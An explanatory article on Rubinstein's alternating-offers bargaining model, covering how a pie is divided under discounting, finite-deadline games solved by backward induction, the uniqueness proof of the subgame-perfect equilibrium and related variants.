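# Rubinstein's alternating-offers bargaining model: dividing a pie when waiting is costly

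## What is the pie-division problem, and what are the rules of Rubinstein's game?

The pie-division problem is the simplest form of bargaining that economists study. Two people can share a gain if they agree how to split it, but if they never agree, neither gets anything. For example, if the owner of a house would accept any price above $250,000 and a buyer would pay up to $300,000, a sale creates a gain of $50,000, and the price determines how they split it. Economists call the gain a pie, give it a size of 1 and write a split as a pair of shares, so (0.6, 0.4) means 60 per cent for player 1 and 40 per cent for player 2. Both players want a deal, but each wants a different one. According to Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Modeling Bargaining*, bargaining differs from other mixtures of common and opposed interests in that no agreement takes effect without the consent of every party.

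In 1982 the Israeli economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game in which two players take turns proposing how to split a pie and lose something by waiting. He proved that, under his assumptions about their impatience, the game has one credible outcome, which the players reach in the first round. This was surprising because economists had long doubted that any theory could single out one split.

The doubt goes back at least to Edgeworth, who argued in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) that competition among many traders narrows the terms on which they can deal, while two isolated traders may end up anywhere within a range. Theory could put two limits on their deal. It would be efficient, meaning that no change could make one trader better off without making the other worse off, and both would prefer it to no deal. For a pie, these limits exclude only splits that waste some of the pie or leave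 a player with nothing. An even split satisfies both limits, and so does (0.99, 0.01), because one player can gain only if the other loses and both players get something.

For years economists filled this gap with "bargaining ability", which Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) call a vague notion in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory (the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide), left the choice of split to the players' psychology. But nobody can measure bargaining ability before the deal, so the term only renames the result. If the house sells for $290,000, we say the owner had more of it than the buyer, and if it sells for $260,000, we say she had less.

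Rubinstein began his paper by separating three questions: what two people will agree on if both are rational, what people agree on in practice, and what agreement would be just. The answers can easily differ. Two brothers who inherit a boat might settle on 60:40 because one of them can't stand quarrels, while a judge might think 50:50 was fair. Two rational bargainers in their place might agree on either split or a different one. Rubinstein's model addresses the first question. Binmore and his co-authors acknowledge that this kind of theory has little bearing on what a reasonable arbiter should decide, and they don't offer it as a manual for people who want to bargain better.

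Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, had already answered the question about rational players, without describing any haggling. He measured each player's gain over no deal in utility, a number that stands for how much a person wants something, including a gamble. He then listed axioms, or conditions that any sensible solution should meet. The solution must be efficient. If the situation is symmetric, so that swapping the two players changes nothing, they must gain equally. If the players would choose a certain deal from a large set, they must still choose it when some of the other deals are removed. And because utility has no natural unit, the scale used for either player's gains can't matter. Nash proved that the only rule meeting these conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two gains. If two players value the pie by the size of their share, and one of them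 gets x, the product is x(1 − x), which is 0.24 at a 60:40 split and peaks at 0.25 when they split evenly. The gains need not be equal, though. In Nash's example, two people barter objects such as a book, a bat and a knife, and the swap with the largest product gains one of them 12 units and the other 5.

Nash's axioms leave out the bargaining procedure, including who speaks first, how soon a counter-offer follows a refusal, and how much each side loses from a week of stalemate. But people settle in large part because they lose by waiting. The economist John Cross remarked in 1969 that if the date of an agreement did not matter, it would not matter whether the parties ever agreed. By 1972, the Swedish economist Ingolf Ståhl had studied a game in which two players alternate offers up to a known last round and get nothing if they have not agreed by then. He found its outcome by reasoning backwards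 from that round.

### The rules

Rubinstein's game has no deadline. Player 1 proposes a split of the pie, and player 2 accepts or rejects it. If she accepts, they take their shares and the game ends. If she rejects, one period of time passes and she proposes a split, which player 1 accepts or rejects. If he rejects, another period passes and he proposes again, and so on. Each round consists of one offer and the reply to it. The player who makes the offer is the proposer, and the player who replies is the responder.

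Players are not bound by their past offers or refusals. A player who offered the other side 0.5 in round 1 may offer 0.3 in round 3, and a player may accept less than she once refused. There is no last round, so after every rejection both players expect another chance to agree. Slantchev (2008), in *Game Theory*, defends this assumption against readers who find it absurd because people do not live for ever, explaining that it requires only that no outside rule stops the players at a set date when both would rather carry on. If they reject every offer for ever, each gets nothing, which is the worst outcome for both.

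The game has two further conditions. Each player sees every offer and reply and knows the other's preferences, so neither can bluff about how much a delay hurts. The players also care only about which deal they reach and when, so a low opening offer insults nobody, and nobody feels foolish for accepting less than she turned down a round earlier. Osborne and Rubinstein acknowledge that the second condition rules out many psychological considerations.

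### What the players want

The rules don't specify how much worse off a delay makes a player, and without that, refusing an offer has no downside. Rubinstein therefore makes five assumptions about how a player ranks pairs of a share and the date the player receives it.

1. Pie is desirable. On any given date a player prefers a larger share to a smaller one.
2. Time is valuable. A player would rather have the same share sooner than later, and would rather have it late than never agree.
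3. Preferences are continuous. They don't jump: if a player strictly prefers 0.5 now to 0.52 next round, the preference survives a small enough change in either share.
4. Preferences are stationary. Whether a player prefers 0.5 on one date to 0.55 one round later depends on the two shares and the length of the wait, and the answer is the same in round 1 as in round 50.
5. Larger shares need more compensation for delay. The more pie a player could have now, the more extra pie it takes to make her equally happy to wait a round.

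Pie and time being desirable will surprise nobody, and continuity is a technical convenience. Stationarity carries more weight. Because of it, and because there is no last round, the game that player 1 faces when he makes an offer in round 3 is an exact copy of the one he faced in round 1. The fifth assumption is the least obvious. A player who pays a flat fee for each round of talks, say 0.01 of the pie in lawyers' bills, breaks it, because waiting costs her the same whether she stands to get a sliver or nearly everything. (Rubinstein covered that case as well, with a weaker version of the assumption, and its results are rather different.)

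The usual way to satisfy all five is to give each player a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. Each round of delay multiplies the present value of a share by δ, so a share x that arrives after t rejections is worth δᵗx now. In Slantchev's example, δ is 0.9 and the amount is 2, which is worth 1.8 if it arrives one round later, 1.62 after two rounds, about 0.7 after ten, and practically nothing after a hundred. A more patient player has a higher δ, and the two players' discount factors may differ.

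The formula satisfies the fifth assumption. With δ = 0.9, a player who could have 0.36 today needs 0.4 next round to wait, which is 0.04 extra, while a player who could have 0.72 today needs 0.8, which is 0.08 extra. The formula is a special case, because Binmore and colleagues note that preferences of the kind Rubinstein assumed allow a player to value a share by any continuous function that rises with its size, with the result then multiplied by δᵗ. A player can therefore value the second half of the pie less than the first.

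Suppose that both players have a discount factor of 0.9. Player 1 opens by proposing (0.6, 0.4), and player 2 refuses and proposes (0.45, 0.55), which he accepts. The pie has not shrunk, but both players have waited a round for it, so at the start of the game his share is worth 0.405 and hers 0.495. An even split in round 1 would have been better for both of them, even though player 2 got the larger share by refusing.

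### Which threats count

In game theory, a strategy specifies what a player will propose or reply after every possible history, where a history is the list of all offers and replies so far. This includes histories that the player's own strategy would prevent. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) explain in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that the other player has to form a view of what would happen if she did something unexpected, and the parts of the strategy that cover these histories can represent that view.

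A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. It is the standard notion of a stable outcome in game theory, but it is nearly useless for this game.

To see why, suppose that player 2 always proposes (0.2, 0.8) and rejects any offer that gives her less than 0.8. Player 1 also always proposes (0.2, 0.8), and he accepts any offer that gives him at least 0.2. Both still have a discount factor of 0.9. If player 1 offered her less, she would refuse, and he could get at most 0.2 a round later, which is worth 0.18 now. If player 2 refused his offer of 0.8, she could get at most 0.8 later. Neither gains by switching, so these strategies are a Nash equilibrium in which the players agree on (0.2, 0.8) at once.

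The same argument works for any share, not just 0.8. In *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, Ray uses strategies of this form to show that every possible division of the pie is the result of some Nash equilibrium. Like Edgeworth's theory, Nash equilibrium therefore leaves the division undetermined.

But player 2's oath is an empty threat. Suppose player 1 ignores it and offers her 0.75. Her strategy is to refuse, propose (0.2, 0.8) in the next round and get 0.8, which is worth only 0.72 to her now. Once she has the offer, she would therefore accept it, as she would any offer between 0.72 and 0.8. Her threat deters player 1 only because he never tests it in this equilibrium, and Nash equilibrium requires a strategy to be the best choice only as seen from the start of the game.

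The German economist Reinhard Selten drew attention to this weakness in 1965, and Rubinstein adopted his remedy, subgame-perfect equilibrium, under the name "perfect equilibrium". A subgame is what remains of a game after a particular history. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the two strategies are best replies to each other in every subgame, including those the players would never reach if both kept to their strategies. The strategies built on player 2's oath fail this test because, in the subgame that begins when player 1 has just offered 0.75, player 2 does better to accept. Rubinstein's theorem is that exactly one split can result from a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

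All this assumes that a player can't bind herself by words alone. Binmore and his co-authors share the scepticism of the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 questioned how far bargainers can make genuine commitments. They call a "final offer" "mere bombast" unless the player who makes it would want to stand by it once the other side had called the bluff. A real commitment would change the game. Suppose player 2 had first left a deposit worth 0.08 of the pie with a lawyer, who keeps it if she settles for less than 0.8. Accepting 0.75 would then leave her with 0.67, while waiting a round for 0.8 would be worth 0.72 now, so her threat to hold out would be credible. Rubinstein's rules contain no such move. If player 1 could commit himself to hold out for some share, player 2 could do no better than commit herself to hold out for the rest. Since that is true of any share he might name, the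 outcome would again be indeterminate.

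## Why does a deadline decide the split, and what changes without one?

A deadline makes the last offer final because nobody can make a counter-offer after the last round. A player can't do this just by calling an offer final. The importance of the deadline is easiest to see by starting with the shortest possible game and lengthening it, as Osborne and Rubinstein do in their lecture notes.

### The last offer when waiting is free

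Suppose that player 1 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and both players get nothing if player 2 rejects it. This game has one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which player 1 demands the whole pie and player 2 accepts. She would accept any offer above zero, because refusing leaves her with nothing. Player 1 would therefore never offer her a positive amount, since she would also accept half of it. An offer of exactly zero leaves her indifferent, but she can't refuse it in equilibrium, because player 1 would then want to offer the smallest positive amount, and no such amount exists.

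Most people in experiments don't behave like this. According to Osborne and Rubinstein, many people want a fair split and would rather turn down an insulting offer than take it.

If the players have several rounds and waiting is free, a share in the last round is worth as much as the same share in the first. If they reach the last round, they are playing the take-it-or-leave-it game, and the player who makes the offer takes everything. That player can therefore reject every earlier offer and be sure of the whole pie. Neither the number of rounds nor the order of the earlier offers makes a difference. If player 1 makes the offers in rounds 1 to 99 and player 2 makes the offer in round 100, player 2 gets the whole pie.

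If neither player loses anything by waiting, player 2 gets the whole pie in the two-round version, but she could get it in either round. Osborne (2018), in *Microeconomic Theory II*, points out that player 1 can open with any offer. Player 2 will refuse anything short of the whole pie, and she may refuse even that, because she can have it a round later.

Economists call this method backward induction. It means solving the last round, treating its result as known while solving the round before it, and continuing to the start. Ståhl used it in his dissertation, *Bargaining theory*. He applied his theory to questions such as how many of its own shares a company should pay for each share of a company it is buying, and how a tax on wages affects talks between employers and workers. In his games without a deadline, as Binmore and colleagues explain, he assumed that the players' attitudes to delay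 change over time, so that a "critical period" arrives in which one player would rather give in than go on, whatever might happen next. He could then reason backward from that period as if it were the last round.

### The last offer when waiting is costly

Suppose next that both players have a discount factor of 0.9 and take turns making offers, starting with player 1. With two rounds, player 2 makes the last offer and would take the whole pie in round 2, which is worth 0.9 to her in round 1. This is her continuation value, the present value of what she can expect if she rejects the current offer. Player 1 therefore has to offer her 0.9 and keeps 0.1.

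With three rounds, player 1 makes the first and last offers. If player 2 rejects the first offer, she becomes the proposer with two rounds left and keeps 0.1. That is worth only 0.09 to her in round 1, so player 1 offers her 0.09 and keeps 0.91. With four rounds, player 2 can expect 0.91 if she rejects the first offer, which is worth 0.819 in round 1, so player 1 keeps 0.181.

The same step works for any number of rounds. Let P(T) be the share that a proposer keeps with T rounds left, counting the current one. The responder will be the proposer in the next round, so her continuation value is δP(T − 1), and the proposer keeps the rest:

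P(T) = 1 − δP(T − 1), with P(1) = 1.

University of Waterloo's *Finite Horizon Bilateral Bargaining (Stahl)* writes out the result for an odd number of rounds as the alternating sum 1 − δ + δ² − … + δᵀ⁻¹. A single formula covers odd and even numbers:

P(T) = (1 − (−δ)ᵀ) / (1 + δ).

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter on negotiation, gives a proof by induction. The term (−δ)ᵀ is positive when T is even and negative when T is odd, so each extra round moves the opening proposer's share to the other side of 1/(1 + δ), which is about 0.526 when δ = 0.9.

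| Rounds (T) | Who makes the last offer | Player 1's share | Player 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 0.181 | 0.819 |
| 10 | Player 2 | 0.343 | 0.657 |
| 11 | Player 1 | 0.691 | 0.309 |
| 50 | Player 2 | 0.524 | 0.476 |

Adding up the losses from delay gives the same shares and shows where the swings come from. In general, a proposer can claim whatever a rejection would destroy. In the three-round game, the pie is worth 1 in round 1, 0.9 in round 2, 0.81 in round 3 and nothing after that, so rejecting the three offers in turn would destroy 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81. Player 1 proposes in rounds 1 and 3, so he gets 0.1 + 0.81 = 0.91. Player 2 proposes in round 2, so she gets 0.09. Player 1's share is so large because he makes the last offer, and rejecting it would destroy all that is left of the pie.

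This also explains why the swings die out. With 50 rounds, the pie is worth less than 0.006 by the time of the last offer, so the right to make that offer is worth almost nothing. If the players are more patient, the swings may still be large after 50 rounds. When δ is 0.99, player 1 gets 0.198 of the pie in a game of 50 rounds and 0.803 in a game of 51, because the pie still has more than half its value at the last offer.

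A deadline can matter even if the players don't lose everything when it passes. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a plaintiff and a defendant take turns proposing a settlement before a court date. Suppose the judge would award the plaintiff $100,000, and each side pays its lawyer $100 for each day of talks and another $20,000 if the case goes to trial. If the defendant makes the last offer, she offers $80,000, which is what the plaintiff would have left after a trial. If the plaintiff makes it, he asks for $120,000, which is what a trial would cost the defendant. When the number of days is even, all but one of the daily fees cancel as we work back from the last offer. The two sides therefore settle on the first day, for $80,100 if the defendant has the last offer and $119,900 if the plaintiff has it.

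*Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit* (van Damme, Selten and Winter, 1989) shows that the swings also need a finely divisible pie to die out. Suppose the pie is a dollar that can only be split into whole cents, and δ is 0.995, so a round's delay costs half a cent on the whole dollar. Player 2 makes the last offer and can be sure of at least 99 cents. In the round before, she would turn down 98 cents, because 99 cents a round later is worth about 98.5 cents now, so player 1 can keep at most one cent. When player 2 proposes in the round before that, she needs to offer him only one cent, and so on back to the start. She gets about 99 cents however many rounds there are, whereas with a divisible pie the split approaches an almost even one as the number of rounds grows.

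### Taking the deadline away

When the pie is divisible, the opening proposer in Rubinstein's game, which has no deadline, also gets the limiting share of 1/(1 + δ). Binmore and colleagues report that if a game without a deadline has a unique equilibrium outcome, that outcome must be the limit of the outcomes of the same game cut off after more and more rounds. But backward induction can't show that the outcome is unique, because there is no last round to start from. Uniqueness can't be assumed either, as a simpler game shows.

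Suppose that player 1 makes all the offers and waiting is free. With a deadline, he would get the whole pie because he would make the last offer. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that without a deadline, any split can result from a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In an equilibrium that gives the split (0.2, 0.8), player 1 always offers that split, and player 2 accepts only offers that give her at least 0.8. If he offers her 0.75, she loses nothing by refusing, because he will offer 0.8 in the next round. Her threat to refuse is therefore credible, and player 1 can do no better than offer her 0.8. In Rubinstein's game, the same threat is not credible because waiting is costly.

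The players may even never agree. Suppose player 1 always demands the whole pie and player 2 rejects every offer. If he ever offers anything else, he then offers her the whole pie in every later round, and she accepts nothing less. Player 1 has no reason to make a reasonable offer, because player 2 would take it as a sign of weakness, refuse it and get everything a round later. Player 2 has no reason to accept his usual demand, because it gives her nothing. Neither can gain by changing strategy after any history, so this is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, although almost any deal would leave both better off.

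If a share is worth less the later it arrives, the only one of these equilibria that remains is the one in which player 1 takes everything. Suppose the most player 2 could get in any equilibrium is 0.5 and her discount factor is 0.9. If she rejects an offer, she can expect at most 0.5 a round later, which is worth 0.45 now. She would therefore accept 0.46, so player 1 would never need to give her 0.5. The same argument rules out every other amount above zero, because the most she can get must be no larger than 0.9 times itself.

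Player 1's own patience plays no part in this argument, so he gets the whole pie even if he is very impatient and player 2 is almost perfectly patient. The size of her discount factor doesn't matter either, as long as it is even slightly below 1. If it is exactly 1, she loses nothing by waiting, and any split is possible.

Binmore and colleagues leave one-sided models of this kind out of their survey because these models give all the bargaining power to the player who makes the offers, which doesn't fit comfortably with the usual meaning of bargaining. When the players take turns, a player who refuses an offer makes the next one, so she can gain by refusing a low offer. With a discount factor of 0.9 for both players, taking turns raises player 2's share from 0 to 0.474.

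### Shorter rounds before a fixed deadline

In the table, a game with 50 rounds lasts 50 times as long as a game with one. The deadline stops mattering because each extra round puts it further away. But some deadlines are fixed. *A Characterization of a Limit Solution for Finite Horizon Bargaining Problems* (Imai and Salonen, 2012) gives the example of two companies that want to agree on a merger before a tax benefit expires. They can't move the date, so they can fit in more rounds only by exchanging offers faster.

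Suppose two players take turns making offers for one week, during which the pie loses a tenth of its value. If they exchange offers twice as often, the pie shrinks about half as much per round but is still worth 0.9 at the deadline. In the formula, δ moves towards 1 as T grows, but δᵀ stays at 0.9. The opening proposer's share then approaches 0.95 if he makes the last offer and 0.05 if he doesn't, so it doesn't converge to a single value as offers become more frequent.

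One way to remove the advantage of making the last offer is to choose who makes each offer at random. In *Ståhl's bargaining model* (1991), the economist Tomas Sjöström gives the players a week to agree and has them toss a fair coin at the start of each round to decide who makes the offer. He proved that, without discounting, the outcome approaches the discrete Raiffa solution as the rounds become shorter, and that with very little discounting it ends up close to that solution. The players would reach the discrete Raiffa solution if they started from no deal and repeatedly moved to the average of two deals, each the best for one player among those that leave the other no worse off than their current position. According to the economist Trockel, the statistician Howard Raiffa proposed it in the early 1950s, at almost the same time as Nash published his own solution.

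Each averaging step corresponds to one round of backward induction. Suppose that player 1 values a share by its size while player 2 values it by its square root, so that a quarter of the pie is worth half as much to her as the whole. Waiting is free, and a coin toss decides who makes the offer in each round. In the last round, each player has an even chance of taking everything, worth 0.5 to each on average. In the round before, if player 1 wins the toss, he must leave player 2 a quarter of the pie, which is worth 0.5 to her, and he keeps 0.75. If she wins, she must leave him half and keeps the other half, which is worth 0.707 to her. Before the toss, the round is worth 0.625 to player 1 and 0.604 to player 2. One round earlier, the figures are 0.630 and 0.608, and after that they hardly change, so player 1 ends up with about 0.63 of the pie.

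Nash's solution gives player 1 more, two-thirds of the pie (0.667), because that share maximizes the product of the two players' gains. The two solutions agree if both players value a share by its size, because each solution then splits the pie evenly.

The difference matters because the game without a deadline leads to Nash's solution. Imai and Salonen recall that as the deadline recedes, the outcome of the finite game approaches that of the infinite game, which in turn approaches Nash's solution as the players' shared discount factor approaches 1. "Many rounds" can therefore mean two different limits, which give player 1 different shares in this example. He gets 0.667 if the deadline recedes before the rounds become short, and 0.63 if the rounds become short while the deadline stays fixed and the players lose almost nothing by waiting until then.

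*Finite Horizon Bargaining and the Consistent Field* (Gomes, Hart and Mas-Colell, 1997) explains how the two are connected. In the two-player version of its game, a coin again picks the proposer, but each rejection carries a small risk that the talks collapse and both players get nothing. As this risk shrinks and the number of rounds grows, the outcome depends on the probability that the talks would survive until the last round if the players kept rejecting offers. The outcome approaches Raiffa's solution if this probability approaches 1, and Nash's if it approaches 0. For values in between, it lies between the two. Imai and Salonen obtain a similar result for discounting, with the probability replaced by the fraction of the pie's value that is left at the deadline. The merging companies therefore need to know how much of the gain from merging would be left on the last day, as well as whether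 they have time for hundreds of offers.

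## How is the game without a deadline solved, and why is there only one solution?

Without a deadline, there is no last round from which to start backward induction. But each time player 1 makes an offer, he faces the same game he faced in round 1. What he can get by moving first therefore depends on what he could get by moving first two rounds later, and the two amounts are equal. This gives an equation with one unknown, which we can solve.

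Suppose that the players have discount factors δ1 and δ2, both above 0 and below 1. Rubinstein proved that the game then has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium. In round 1, player 1 proposes to keep

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2),

and player 2 accepts at once. If the players are equally patient, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + δ), the share that the opening proposer approaches as a deadline moves further away.

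### Finding the split

Assume for now that both players use stationary strategies, so each always makes the same offer and applies the same rule for accepting. Let x be the share player 1 keeps when he proposes, and y the share player 2 keeps when she proposes.

When player 2 hears an offer, she compares it with her continuation value. If she refuses, she proposes in the next round and keeps y, which is worth δ2y now. She would turn down anything less than that, and if player 1 offered her more, he would be giving away pie for nothing. He therefore offers her exactly δ2y:

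1 − x = δ2y.

When player 2 proposes, player 1 can refuse and keep x a round later, which is worth δ1x now. She offers him exactly that:

1 − y = δ1x.

Economists call these indifference conditions because each responder does equally well by accepting or refusing. Substituting for y gives x = 1 − δ2(1 − δ1x), and solving for x gives the formula in the theorem. Player 2's share when she proposes is y = (1 − δ1)/(1 − δ1δ2), the same formula with the players swapped.

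Suppose that player 1's discount factor is 0.9 and player 2's is 0.8. Then 1 − δ1δ2 is 0.28. If player 1 moves first, he keeps 0.2/0.28 = 0.714 and player 2 gets 0.286. If player 2 moves first, she keeps 0.1/0.28 = 0.357 and player 1 gets 0.643. Both conditions hold, because 0.286 is 0.8 times 0.357, and 0.643 is 0.9 times 0.714.

Player 1's complete strategy is to propose (0.714, 0.286) whenever it is his turn and to accept any offer that gives him at least 0.643. Player 2's strategy is to propose (0.643, 0.357) and to accept any offer that gives her at least 0.286. Refusing exactly 0.286 would be just as good for her, but she accepts it for the same reason that a player accepts zero in the take-it-or-leave-it game.

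### Checking that no deviation pays

These strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium only if neither player can gain by deviating after any history. If player 1 asks for more than 0.714, player 2 refuses and he gets 0.643 a round later, which is worth 0.579 now. If he asks for less, she accepts and he gets less than 0.714. When he replies to an offer, refusing brings him 0.714 a round later, which is worth 0.643 now, so he does best to accept 0.643 or more and refuse anything less.

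Player 2 keeps 0.357 when she proposes. If she asks for more, player 1 refuses and she gets 0.286 a round later, which is worth only 0.229 now. When she replies to an offer, refusing gets her 0.357 a round later, which is worth 0.286 now, so she is right to accept 0.286 or more and refuse anything less. She would want to carry out this threat to refuse, unlike the oath to refuse anything below 0.8.

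In each of these checks, a player makes one different choice and then returns to the original strategy. The checks also rule out gains from longer plans, such as refusing five offers in a row and demanding more each time. Under the single-deviation principle, if no player can gain by one different choice after any history, then no player can gain by any combination of different choices.

In a game with a last round, the one-deviation principle follows from backward induction. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that it needs a separate proof here, and in some endless games it is false. Suppose a woman wins a prize only if she never presses a button, and she plans to press it every day. Skipping one day, or a hundred, gains her nothing, because she still presses the button afterwards. No single change improves her plan, yet she would win the prize if she never pressed the button.

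Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, proves that the principle holds if events in the distant future hardly matter to the players. The woman's game fails this condition because her prize depends on what she does for ever. Rubinstein's game meets the condition because the players discount future payoffs.

Suppose, for example, that some elaborate plan beat player 1's equilibrium strategy by 0.05. After 36 rejections, even the whole pie is worth less than 0.023 to him at the start of the game. So if he follows the plan only up to that point and then returns to his equilibrium strategy, he still gains at least 0.027. The last departure from his equilibrium strategy in this shorter plan is a single deviation. No single deviation makes him better off, so he loses nothing by undoing it. He can then undo the departure before it, and so on back to the start. He would then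 be following his equilibrium strategy in every round and still be at least 0.027 better off than if he followed it, which is impossible. So the elaborate plan can't exist.

### Why there is no other equilibrium

The argument so far shows that an equilibrium exists but leaves open whether there are others, perhaps with complicated strategies in which a player's demands depend on what the other side has offered. The best-known proof that there are no others comes from Shaked and Sutton's *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1984), which studies how a firm bargains with its workers when it can, with some difficulty, replace them with unemployed outsiders.

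Their method is to look only at the best and worst payoffs that any equilibrium could give, without describing the equilibria themselves. Let M1 be the highest payoff that player 1 gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when he moves first. Let m2 be the lowest payoff that player 2 gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when she moves first. (Strictly, M1 is the smallest number that no equilibrium payoff exceeds, and m2 the largest number that none falls below, because we can't assume in advance that some equilibrium reaches them.)

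Begin with player 2 as the proposer. If player 1 refuses her offer, he moves first in the next round. Whatever happens then, he gets at most M1, which is worth δ1M1 now, so he accepts any offer above δ1M1. If an equilibrium gave player 2 less than 1 − δ1M1, she could do better by offering him a sliver more than δ1M1 and keeping the rest. Therefore

m2 ≥ 1 − δ1M1.

In words, a proposer never has to give the responder more than the best result the responder could hope for by waiting.

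Now let player 1 be the proposer. If player 2 refuses his offer, she moves first in the next round and gets at least m2, which is worth δ2m2 now. No equilibrium can give her less than that, since she always has the option of refusing. The two players' payoffs can't add up to more than 1, so

M1 ≤ 1 − δ2m2.

A proposer can keep at most what is left after giving the responder the least she could get by waiting. This limit also holds in equilibria where the players agree only after a delay, because delay reduces the sum of their payoffs. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, treats delay as a separate case. If player 2 refuses player 1's opening offer, player 1 can expect at most δ1M1, which is less than M1, so his highest payoff can't come from an equilibrium with delay.

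Each inequality limits one unknown in terms of the other. Replacing m2 in the limit on M1 with the least it can be gives

M1 ≤ 1 − δ2(1 − δ1M1),

and therefore

M1 ≤ (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2).

With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the inequality is M1 ≤ 0.2 + 0.72M1, so M1 is at most 0.714. We have already found an equilibrium that gives player 1 a share of 0.714, so M1 is also at least 0.714 and must equal it. Then m2 is at least 1 − 0.9 × 0.714 = 0.357, and since player 2 gets 0.357 in the known equilibrium when she moves first, m2 is exactly 0.357.

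By the same argument with the players swapped, player 2's highest payoff when she moves first is 0.357 and player 1's lowest payoff when he moves first is 0.714. Each player's highest and lowest payoffs when moving first are therefore equal, so all equilibria give the same payoffs.

Rasmusen (1999), in *Bargaining*, sets out the calculation in a table with three rounds. The calculation resembles that for a game with a deadline after three rounds, except that the last proposer gets an unknown share M, the most a proposer can get in equilibrium, instead of the whole pie. The same player proposes two rounds earlier and must also get M then, which gives an equation with only one solution. The lowest equilibrium share satisfies the same equation, so it equals M.

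To see why no other split works, suppose that an equilibrium gave player 1 a share of 0.814, which is 0.1 more than the theorem allows. Player 2 would accept the remaining 0.186 only if she expected no more than 0.232 from proposing in the next round, because 0.8 times 0.232 is 0.186. She would expect so little only if player 1 would refuse anything below about 0.768. He would refuse such offers only if he expected at least 0.853 from proposing in the round after that.

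An equilibrium that gives him 0.814 therefore depends on one that gives him 0.853. By the same steps, that one depends on an equilibrium that gives him 0.907, then 0.982, then 1.086. The last is impossible because it gives him more than the whole pie, so none of the others exist either.

Each pass through the argument divides player 1's excess over 0.714 by δ1δ2, here 0.72, which makes the excess larger. If neither player lost anything by waiting, δ1δ2 would be 1 and the excess would never grow. The two inequalities would then reduce to M1 ≤ M1, which is true for every value of M1.

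### Narrowing the range of replies

Manea gives a second proof by removing choices that would be bad for a player whatever the other player did afterwards, then choices that have become bad because of the earlier removals, and so on. This method doesn't start from an equilibrium.

In the example, player 1 can never get more than the whole pie in the next round, which is worth 0.9 to him now. He should therefore accept any offer above 0.9, and by the same reasoning player 2 should accept any offer above 0.8. Once player 2 knows his rule, she can refuse an offer, propose slightly more than 0.9 for him in the next round and keep almost 0.1, which is worth almost 0.08 to her now. So she should never accept less than 0.08. Player 1 can then never get more than 0.92 in the next round, which is worth 0.828 to him now, so he should accept any offer above 0.828. Each repetition of this argument narrows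 the range of offers that a player might either accept or refuse.

| Pass | Player 1 refuses below | Player 1 accepts above | Player 2 refuses below | Player 2 accepts above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.828 | 0.080 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.310 | 0.776 | 0.138 | 0.552 |
| 3 | 0.403 | 0.739 | 0.179 | 0.478 |
| 10 | 0.619 | 0.652 | 0.275 | 0.305 |

The ranges shrink towards the equilibrium thresholds, 0.643 for player 1 and 0.286 for player 2. Reaching the exact prediction takes many passes of reasoning. In the table, player 2's reply to an offer of 0.3 is still open after three passes and remains open, though only just, after ten. Each pass requires a player to rely on the other having completed the previous one.

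### Why the players agree in round 1

Player 1 gets a payoff of 0.714 in every equilibrium when he moves first. That alone doesn't show that the players agree at once, since he could get the same payoff from a larger share that arrives later. But player 2 can always refuse his opening offer and get 0.357 a round later, which is worth 0.286 to her now, so their payoffs must add up to at least 1. If the players agreed a round late, player 1's payoff would be 0.9 times his share and player 2's would be 0.8 times hers, so the sum could not exceed 0.9. They must therefore agree in round 1, and the only split that gives them these payoffs is (0.714, 0.286).

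The equilibrium payoffs are also unique after any history, including one that neither player expected. After nine rejections, for example, player 2 faces the game in which she moves first, and the same argument applies. Binmore and colleagues use this to show that the strategies are unique too. The responder must accept the proposer's equilibrium offer in every round, because otherwise the proposer would get less than the unique equilibrium payoff. The lowest share the responder accepts follows from the share that she or he would keep in the next round. The players must therefore use stationary strategies, even though the proof doesn't assume that they do.

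### Strategies that depend on the past

Binmore and colleagues argue that assuming stationary strategies is hard to justify here, though many economists would have done so for simplicity. Their reason is that a strategy also describes what each player believes the other will do after something unexpected. Suppose player 1 is supposed to offer an even split but has demanded 60 per cent in every round so far. If his strategy is stationary, player 2 must still expect him to offer an even split next time, however many rounds this has gone on, whereas a real bargainer might well change her mind about him.

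The two indifference conditions describe only players who ignore the past, so they can't settle whether such changes of mind create more equilibria. The Shaked–Sutton proof rules this out because M1 and m2 are taken over every subgame-perfect equilibrium, including those in which offers depend on the whole history. After player 1 refuses an offer, play may depend on how low that offer was and on everything before it. But the continuation must still be an equilibrium of the game in which he moves first, so it can't give him more than M1.

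This extra work is necessary because some bargaining games have many possible outcomes even when their simplest equilibria all lead to about the same price. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can trade with one of two buyers. In equilibria where behaviour depends only on the current situation, as the players become more patient, the price approaches half of what the keener buyer would pay or all that the other buyer would pay, whichever is larger. If the buyers value the good at $100 and $60, the price approaches $60. When strategies may also depend on the past, the seller can get any price from $50 to $100, and the players may trade late or the good may go to the buyer who values it less.

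Adding a third player also destroys uniqueness. Suppose all three players share a discount factor δ above 0.5, and the first to refuse an offer makes the next one. With stationary strategies, the proposer gets 1/(1 + 2δ) of the pie. Ray presents an argument by Herrero and Shaked that the players can also sustain very different splits. If the proposer departs from the expected split, at least one of the two responders is offered no more than half of the pie. She refuses because, under the players' strategies, she then gets the whole pie in the next round, which is worth more than half of it to her now. The proposer therefore gains nothing by departing from the expected split, whatever it is.

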